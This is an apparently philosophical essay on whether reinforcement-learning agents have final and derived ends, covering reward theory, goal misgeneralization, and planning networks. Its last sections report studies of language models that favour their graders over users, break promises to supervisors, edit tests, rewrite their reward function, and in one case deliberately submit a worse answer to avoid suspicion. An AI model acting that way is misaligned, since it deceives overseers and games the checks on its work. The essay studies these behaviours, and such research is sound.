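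Stefánsson and Bradley's theory does not fit every risk-averse agent, however. They value a gamble by averaging its possible results, each considered together with the fact that it came from that gamble. So if a half chance of 18 is worth only 4.5 to an agent, at least one of the two results must be worse for having come from a gamble. This is plausible for a father who bets the rent money, since he may think he did wrong even if he wins. But when the worst-half robot finds the recipient in, it receives 20, and nothing in its program lowers the 20 because the office might have been empty. Its caution affects its choices but is not about anything it is trying to bring about, so Buchak's description fits it better. Stefánsson and Bradley's description would fit a robot built to receive a penalty for having run a risk.

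### When goals reduce to summed reward

If caution is neither a reward nor a value estimate, maximizing reward cannot capture everything an agent aims for. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out the conditions a goal must meet for the reward hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a ranking of gambles over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. The ranking must satisfy five axioms, the first four of which come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theory.

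| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The goal ranks any two gambles, possibly as equally good. |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. |
| Independence | Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, does not change their order. |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. |
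| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by that step's discount factor. |

Bowling and colleagues prove that a ranking satisfies all five if and only if it orders the gambles by the expected discounted sum of some reward function that depends only on the latest step. The discount factor may vary from step to step. Because the goal also ranks parts of trips, the reward function is unique except for its scale, so shaping cannot go undetected here as it could in the robots' choices.

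In their example of independence, someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip that yields an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that yields a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. The common Allais choices violate independence. Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence of human irrationality by distinguishing a person's goals from the way she pursues them, and their theorem covers only goals that she can express rationally. Buchak thinks that the Allais choices can be rational, so on her view the theorem leaves out some rational agents.

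The axiom a cautious agent violates, if any, depends on its kind of caution. A robot that averages the square roots of separate payments violates none, because the square roots can themselves be treated as rewards.

A robot that cares about the square root of its total undiscounted return violates temporal γ-indifference, because the reward it has already earned can change how it ranks the same two options. If it has earned nothing, it is indifferent between a sure 5 and an even chance of 20 or 0, since both are worth 2.24. If it has already earned 100, the sure 5 is worth √105, or 10.25, and the gamble is worth 10.48, so it prefers the gamble. A reward function could express this goal if the state included the robot's total reward so far.

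Bowling and colleagues discuss an agent that maximizes average return minus a penalty for variance. It first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. If the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance, the second policy is better, but the agent can follow it only if it remembers the first reward. Bowling and colleagues attribute this problem to the fifth axiom and say that a richer state solves it.

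The richer state solves the problem in this example, but a penalty for variance also conflicts with independence. If the penalty is 3 times the variance, the agent prefers a sure 2 to a sure 0. If each is replaced by an even chance of itself or 0, the first has an average of 1 and a variance of 1, so it scores −2. The second is still a sure 0, so the agent now prefers it. Remembering past rewards does not help, because the score depends on outcomes that could have happened but did not. The state would have to include the chances the agent had faced, which is the orthodox theorist's strategy of putting the risk into the outcomes.

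The worst-half rule conflicts with independence too. Suppose a coin toss each morning, before the robot sets out, decides whether the recipient comes to the hall. On heads he comes, the robot earns 20 and its task ends. On tails the robot must go to the office or use the side door. If it plans to go to the office on tails, half its outcomes are 20, a quarter are 18 and a quarter are 0, so the worst half averages 9. If it plans to use the side door, the worst half averages 5. The robot therefore plans to go to the office, although without the coin toss it prefers the side door.

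### Plans the robot will not carry out

Then the coin comes up tails. From the hall, the robot can go to the office for an even chance of 18 or 0, or take the side door for a sure 5. The worst half of the office outcomes is now 0, so it takes the side door. Its plan had already allowed for tails, and its rewards and discount factor are the same as before.

The rule produces this time inconsistency because its treatment of each outcome depends on how that outcome ranks among all the possible ones. Before the toss, the good outcomes on heads fill the best half, so the worst half contains every outcome on tails, good and bad. After tails, the worst half contains only the mornings when the office is empty. Bowling and colleagues formulate a further axiom, sequential consistency, which requires that the best way to continue from a possible future still be the best once that future arrives. A robot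 that averages over all outcomes satisfies it, because the 20 on heads adds the same amount to both plans' averages.

The woman who bought a gym membership and never used it was inconsistent because the effort of exercising looked larger as it came closer. The robot's inconsistency has nothing to do with delay, but the robot can deal with it in the same ways. It could carry out its original plan, which would mean making different choices in the same hall depending on a coin toss that no longer affects any reward. Or it could foresee that it will take the side door and plan accordingly. Dabney and colleagues' agents in effect do the second, because they learn the returns that follow from using the same cautious rule in later states.

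A related problem arises when the robot considers several trips together. Over four mornings without the coin, and without discounting from one morning to the next, the side door returns 20 in total. Always going to the office returns between 0 and 72, and the worst half of these totals averages 22.5. A robot that ranks four-morning plans therefore goes to the office, while one that judges each morning separately uses the side door every time. The two robots have the same rule and the same rewards, and differ only in where the designer decided that a task ends.

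These reversals are a problem for anyone who infers ends from choices. An observer who assumed that the robot maximized expected reward would have to conclude that it wanted the office before the toss but not afterwards. It is more natural to say that the robot wanted high returns throughout and changed course because of how it weighs gambles. Critics of risk-weighted theories see the change of course as a reason to think this weighing is irrational. Even if they are right, the robot has the same end throughout and pursues it irrationally.

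### Dopamine neurons with different expectations

In 2020, Dabney and a group of neuroscientists reported signs that the brain also learns distributions. On the older theory, dopamine neurons all signal the same prediction error. According to *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning*, the 2020 recordings showed that the neurons differ in their reversal point, the reward size at which a neuron's response changes from negative to positive. They also differ in how strongly they respond to good surprises compared with bad ones. Neurons that respond more strongly to good surprises tend to have higher reversal points, and the researchers could reconstruct the distribution of rewards from the whole group's responses.

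The robot's office example shows why these two differences go together. Suppose a neuron's estimate moves in proportion to the size of each error, and good surprises count three times as much as bad ones. If the reward is equally likely to be 20 or 0, the estimate settles at 15, because 3 × (20 − 15) equals 15 − 0. In a second neuron, where bad surprises count three times as much as good ones, the estimate settles at 5. A reward of 10 would then produce a negative response in the first neuron and a positive one in the second.

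*Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports the same pattern in neurons of the anterior cingulate cortex in monkeys, and finds that the neurons differ consistently in how fast they learn from good and bad surprises. *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning* argues that neurons representing only the average would not show such systematic differences. But the differences may have more than one source. *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* (Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) found that information about reward and about the animal's behaviour is spread unevenly across populations of dopamine neurons. Learning a distribution would not by itself explain why some neurons carry more information about behaviour than others.

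These findings are about what animals predict. An animal with a perfect record of the distribution could choose by the average, by the worst half or by some other rule, as the Atari agents did. The prefrontal study suggests only that such a code might provide the probabilities that risk-sensitive choices need. To learn about risk attitudes, researchers would have to show how the brain combines the different estimates when the animal chooses. Even that would leave open whether the animal's caution was an end, a desire about chances or a way of pursuing its ends.

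The findings complicate theories that identify desire with a single quantity in the reward system. On Pober's theory, a monkey's desire for juice is its expectation of reward. But if some neurons encode an expected reward of 5 and others 15, the strength of the desire depends on how the brain combines them, so the desire already includes a risk attitude. Arpaly and Schroeder's theory faces a different difficulty because a reward of 10 triggers positive learning signals in some neurons and negative ones in others. They can reply that each signal compares the same reward with a different expectation, and that desire is tied to the reward rather than to the signals.

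## Trained networks that act without consulting reward or value estimates

The cautious robots and the averaging ones both chose actions by comparing predicted returns. Many trained networks instead turn a description of the situation into an action without comparing predicted returns or using the rewards that trained them. It is not obvious how the standard mapping applies to such networks.

### How reward trains a policy

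Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The network's weights, θ, determine π(a | s), the probability that it takes action a in state s. In REINFORCE, the simplest of these methods, the agent acts, the trainer adds up the return G that followed each action, and the weights change:

θ ← θ + αG ∇ log π(a | s)

The last term is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. The return multiplies it, so an action that led to a higher return gets a larger push.

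Suppose the delivery robot's choice in the hall depends on a single weight θ, and it goes forward with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0 it uses each exit half the time, and the last term of the update is 0.5 for going forward and −0.5 for the side door. If the robot always goes on from the landing to the office, going forward returns 9 and the side door returns 5. With α at 0.1, a trip to the office raises θ by 0.1 × 9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and a trip through the side door lowers it by 0.25. Each trip makes the exit it used more likely, but a trip to the office changes θ more, so θ rises by 0.1 per trip on average. A few trips in a row through the side door would still lower it, even though the office returns more.

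A value network makes training less erratic. It learns to predict the return from each state, which is 7 for this robot in the hall, and the trainer subtracts the prediction from the return before updating the policy. Going forward returns 2 more than predicted, which raises θ by 0.1. Taking the side door returns 2 less than predicted, and 0.1 × (−2) × (−0.5) is also 0.1, so θ rises again. The average change is the same as before, but every trip now changes θ in the right direction. The policy is the actor and the value network is the critic, as in Dreamer. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular actor-critic method, also limits how much each round of updates can change the policy.

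If training stops when θ is 3, the robot goes forward about 95% of the time. θ does not encode that the office was worth 9 or the side door 5, or that there is an office. The designer can delete the value network without changing the robot's behavior. If she then cuts the office reward to 0, the robot will keep going there. Unlike the robot with a frozen table of action values, it has no prediction of return that the change has made false.

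In a 2026 talk, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin points out that a simple network turns its input into an action in one forward pass, and the reward comes afterwards, when the trainer updates the weights. The reward therefore doesn't affect how the network processed that input. He concludes that this kind of reward does not give the network an experience of its input that feels good or bad. He allows exceptions. In a method called algorithm distillation, a network can connect rewards with its earlier observations and actions, which affects what it does next. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, uses a value network to evaluate possible positions while it plays.

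The timing of reward is weaker evidence about desire, because people can want things they have not received and never will. A network that never receives a reward signal could still have learned to choose whatever it predicts would produce one.

### Does reward become the aim?

Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward training will not generally produce agents that aim at reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. Such an agent would, for example, rather have the reward signal from eating pizza than eat the pizza.

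Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. At those moments the network is probably computing things about trash and bins, so the update strengthens those computations. Later the robot may work out what the button does and could then press it itself. But training has never strengthened a computation that aims at the button, and pressing it would only strengthen the robot's tendency to press it. Turner says reward "chisels" grooves into an agent. He sees no more reason to expect an untrained network to start by thinking about reward than to expect a robot trained in a blue room to start by thinking about blue walls.

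Proofs that a learner converges on the best policy do not persuade him, because they assume the learner tries everything. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, such a learner would eventually have to travel there and take it. A real agent that tried every action once would soon destroy itself, so real agents explore much less.

Turner also denies that reward expresses how good outcomes are or represents final preferences. He cites shaping rewards as the most prominent counterexample. The landing robot illustrates why, since its largest reward is for a place where it never aims to stay. He concedes that people care about reward to some extent, and thinks most would choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure unless they were very hungry. In September 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO,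 which excludes planners with explicit reward models.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that training selects policies that get a lot of reward. He argued that once a system understands the world well, a policy of doing whatever it expects to bring reward should outperform a policy of trying to complete the task, so training should come to favour it. Turner answers that evolution selected for leaving descendants but produced people who care about other things. Training that favours pursuing reward also favours pursuing whatever always accompanies it. If the goal is the only red object in sight, training favours going to red objects just as strongly.

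Whether training favours agents that reason about reward depends largely on whether something else always accompanies the reward. Suppose a camera gives a robot a reward of 10 for entering an office with a parcel, but misses one parcel in ten unless the parcel is on the mat in front of it. A robot that sets its parcel down anywhere in the office averages 9. A robot that aims to have the camera register its parcel uses the mat and gets 10. But a robot that has learned to use the mat without knowing what the camera is for also gets 10, so training in this one building gives no advantage to the robot that understands. If the designer trains a single robot in a thousand buildings with the cameras in different places, the rule about the mat fails, and working out what each camera rewards succeeds everywhere. Turner noted that a broad range of tasks might strengthen reasoning about reward in this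 way, but would just as strongly favour agents that do the rewarded activities.

Byrnes suggested in the same discussion that an agent's early experience could determine whether it comes to care about the task or about reward. If it comes to care about the task first, it may later avoid the situations that would teach it to care about reward. Christiano thought this could work only if reward matched the task perfectly in practice. With human raters, for example, an agent could nearly always get slightly more reward by considering what the rater will like.

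### A learner inside the policy

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, objects that Turner's claim is too strong even with the restriction, because a model-free method can produce a network that is itself a learner. His example is a choice between two levers, one of which gives a reward. A simple network that takes no input learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it after the trainer swaps the two. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, can do better if it also receives its past rewards as input. After a swap, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then changes, although its weights are frozen, because training with frequent swaps has given it a procedure for tracking which lever gives the reward.

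That procedure can approximate Bayes' rule. If the good lever pays 80% of the time, the bad one pays 20%, and the trainer swaps them once in a hundred pulls, an ideal observer who starts 99% sure which lever is good should switch levers after four failures in a row.

Gwern is right that the training method does not determine what kind of agent it produces. His network does consult reward when it acts, but that doesn't show that it aims at reward. It could be using each reward as evidence about which lever is good, much as de Font-Reaulx's agents use reward as evidence of basic value. Gwern says that a one-line rule that adds up recent rewards could replace the network. Only something like the service panel on the landing could show whether the network aims at reward itself.

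### Running past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with PPO on simple video games and then moved objects in the games. They were looking for goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than what its training rewarded. In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end in the 100,000 training levels. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

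| Game | What earned reward | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | the coin | coin at the right-hand end | coin anywhere | ran to the end |
| Maze, first version | the cheese | cheese in the top right corner | cheese anywhere | went to the corner |
| Maze, second version | a yellow line | yellow line anywhere | a red line and a yellow gem | usually went to the gem |
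| Keys and chests | opening chests | twice as many chests as keys | twice as many keys as chests | collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

The share of coins collected can be misleading here, because an agent running to the right often picks up a coin on the way. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat experiment in which the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava.

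These agents had a correct reward function throughout, unlike the robot that looped because its designer had rewarded the wrong thing. The fault was in the training levels, and the agents did much better when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of them. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level could find them anywhere.

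In the second maze, the agent chose the yellow gem over the red line 89% of the time (102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem). It is hard to call this choice wrong, because the reward in training was for a yellow line, and "yellow things" and "lines" both fitted every reward the agent had received.

The keys are the most relevant example for the difference between final and derived ends. A key has value only because it opens a chest, so keys beyond the number of chests have none, but the agent went out of its way to collect them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the keys on its own inventory display. Like the looping robot with its landing, the agent may never have wanted the keys only as a means. Picking up keys regularly came before reward in training, so policy-gradient updates would have strengthened that behavior directly.

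### Two networks with different goals

Langosco and colleagues also found that the actor in CoinRun had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value getting to the wall at the end of the level, even though both networks used the same underlying image-processing layers. They gave the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. An agent that followed the critic's estimates would have stayed at the wall or gone back to it, because those estimates were typically highest just before the wall. Instead, in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right.

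The second of these may not really be a goal. The critic learns to predict returns, and no training level continued beyond the wall, so its lower estimates there may just be poor guesses about an unfamiliar place. Still, the finding fits poorly with the standard mapping, because if the critic's estimates are derived desires, the agent had a derived desire for the wall that had no effect on what it did.

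An agent that always moves right might be aiming for the end of the level, or it might only have a habit of going right. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal way to tell these apart. They calculate how probable the agent's path would be if it were heading for a particular place, averaged over all the places it might be heading for. They then calculate how probable the path would be if the agent were following some fixed rule that maps what is in front of it to an action. The agent counts as goal-directed if the first probability is higher. They tested the method on paths they constructed in a small grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that the agent had a goal when the path led efficiently to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 when the path wandered at random until it met the old route.

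An interpretationist could accept this as a precise version of her standard. Langosco and colleagues note that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in large environments.

### Plans without a model

Planning would be better evidence of an end than running to the right, since a planner has to represent where its actions lead. Researchers have looked for planning in agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

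In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent network called DRC, which learns by a model-free method and does several rounds of internal computation before each move. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes signs that such networks plan. One is that they solve 4.7% more levels if they process the first position ten times before moving, though a network might benefit from extra computation without planning.

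Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied the internal activity of a DRC network. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's activity which way the agent would next push a box off each square, if at all, and from which direction the agent would next step onto each square. The probes did far better with the network's activity than with the board alone, so the network was representing its own future moves.

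The readings for all the squares together form a map of routes. Bush and colleagues watched these routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels the network started on a short route that would not work and replaced it with a longer one. When they made the agent stand still for the first five steps, the map came to match its later behaviour more closely.

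The researchers also changed the agent's plans. In 200 levels with a short and a long path to the boxes, they added activity meaning "never" to the squares on the short path, and activity for the right direction at the start of the long one. The agent then took the long path and solved the level 90% to 99% of the time, depending on which of the network's three layers they altered. Adding random activity of the same strength worked only about 30% of the time. Similar changes to a box's planned route worked 56% to 81% of the time, compared with 4% to 32% for random activity. During training, the network began to benefit reliably from extra time only once it had learned to represent these routes.

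*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* identifies parts of a DRC network that directly represent the tendency to move in a given direction, either soon or further ahead. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) also finds plans that cause behaviour, but leaves identifying the network's goal to later research. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a different kind of network and in a version of Pac-Man, but don't claim that model-free agents generally learn to plan.

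The probes found routes, not estimates of reward, but the routes have something like the structure of derived desires. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent still solved the level, so successful interventions changed the agent's route but not where the boxes ended up. A search that works backwards from the targets also treats them as the place to reach. It is therefore natural to say that the network's end is to have the boxes on the targets. The CoinRun agents are a reason for caution, because nobody can tell from ordinary levels whether the network is after the targets or something that has always gone with them.

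### Language models and their graders

Developers first train language models to predict text, then use reinforcement learning on many kinds of tasks, with automatic graders scoring the answers. Unlike the robot with the button, such a model has already read about reward and graders before reinforcement learning begins. It could learn to pursue the task, a high score from whatever is grading it, or the reward signal itself.

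In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published on OpenAI's research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report that reasoning about how a situation is graded or monitored increased during part of the training of OpenAI's model o3. The increase appeared across safety tests, capability tests and games. They do not consider such reasoning harmful in itself, and say that it may be hard to classify as final rather than instrumental. The essay *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* quotes this last point and is sceptical about the transcripts they published.

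A model's written reasoning may not show what drives its choice. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, instead changed what models believed about their graders and observed what they did. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos, news articles and style guides. One copy learned that the grader prefers one way of writing Python code and users prefer another that works equally well. The other copy learned the reverse. The documents had to give the grader and users different preferences, because a model that learned only what the grader prefers might infer that users want the same thing.

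They checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It correctly identified the models that aimed to please graders or company leaders, but for the model trained to please users, it pointed slightly more to the grader than to users on three of four tests. They attribute this to weak training of that model.

They then tested versions of o3 from four stages of its training, all without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided with the grader more strongly against users, OpenAI's leaders and European law. Their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less.

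In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks and OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and 24% of the time if it had learned the opposite. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. In log-odds, which allow for rates near 0 or 100%, the gap grew from about 0.75 to 4.2. A test that involved falsifying reports gave a similar result.

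Training that rewards cheating appears to have the same effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to edit the tests that checked their work. After this training, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other.

These results come mostly from short programming tasks, and the o3 findings come from a single training run. A released model may also behave differently from the versions seen in training. According to a comment on *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the released o3 scored lower than two of the training versions, possibly because of safety training. It is uncertain whether safety training removes the tendency or hides it.

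Højmark and colleagues also summarise findings from other developers and evaluators. Anthropic reported that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of a grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. METR, an independent evaluator, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. Models have also exceeded their permissions during tests, but this alone does not show what goals they were pursuing.

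In one case, a version of Claude Mythos got unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model that wanted only the highest score on that task would have submitted the correct answers. Mythos may have wanted to avoid being caught, or to earn a score that would stand.

### Reward hacking and wanting reward

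Turner has replied to people who think his claim is refuted by models that write code to pass the tests without solving the problem. He says such a model has found an unintended way to satisfy the specification. His claim was about agents that want the reward signal for its own sake and would, for example, alter their reward function to issue the largest possible number. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gradually encouraged a model to rewrite its own reward function, and the model did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials.

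Even a model that reasons about getting a high reward might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating what it has read about AI systems, or seeking reward as a means to something else. But Turner now thinks reward optimizers are more likely than he thought in 2022. He had argued that agents would learn to care about other things before they had any concept of reward, and he admits that this doesn't hold for models that have read about reward. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer.

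The distinction is sound, but it doesn't explain everything that Højmark and colleagues found. In the promise test, breaking the promise satisfied the grader and also completed the task, so a model devoted to its task might have done the same. The coding style tests are harder to explain this way, because both styles complete the task and the model chose the one it thought the grader preferred. One published transcript comes close to meeting Turner's definition. The user asked for an odd number, the model could see that a grader rewarded even ones, and it gave an even number. The researchers picked this transcript as a striking example, but in their targeted tests two o3 versions took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts. So these versions often pursued a grader's approval, but there is much less evidence that any model pursues the reward signal itself.

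### What the standard mapping can say

If the standard mapping takes an agent's final ends from the reward function that trained it, the CoinRun agent has a final desire for the coin it runs past. Neither the actor nor the critic responds to the coin, even though it is in plain view. This counts against defending the mapping by saying that the agent wants the coin but mistakenly believes it is at the end of the level.

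If the mapping instead takes an agent's ends from the rewards and value estimates it uses when it acts, the finished network has no ends. This is plausible for the robot with one weight, which has something like a habit of going forward, but much less plausible for the Sokoban network, which forms plans and revises them. Arpaly and Schroeder's theory has a similar consequence. They hold that an agent desires what triggers learning in it, and a network with frozen weights can no longer learn or, unlike the sleeping woman's brain, be ready to. On their theory, a designer could remove all of a network's desires by switching off its updates, although it would go on acting exactly as before.

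A defender might look for values hidden in the policy, since Fox and Loewenstein hold that methods of this kind are not free of value. Such values can be found if the designer gives the agent a bonus for keeping its choices random, as Langosco and colleagues did. Training then tends towards a noisily optimal policy, and an observer could work out from the robot's mistakes that going forward was worth about 4 more than the side door.

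But suppose the designer trains three robots this way, one with the office robot's reward, one with the landing robot's and one with the penalty robot's. If training succeeds, all three will have the same policy, because their rewards differ only by shaping. The earlier versions of these robots stored different numbers, but these three could be identical in every respect. The mapping would still assign them different final ends because of rewards that none of them has any record of. A theory of what an agent wants now should not assign different wants to identical agents.

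When the documents changed what the late o3 versions believed about their grader, the models' willingness to break a promise changed too, as a derived desire should when the belief behind it changes. This suggests that their honesty was largely a means to approval. Approval might itself be a means to something else, such as avoiding further modification, and Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot determine whether it is. They note that a model that seeks approval as a means has no reason to please graders who can no longer affect anything it cares about. Researchers could therefore teach a model that its grader's scores no longer affect it, and see whether it still does what the grader prefers. If it stopped, it would have been seeking approval as a means. If it continued, approval might be its final end, or it might be acting from habit, like the heavily trained rats.
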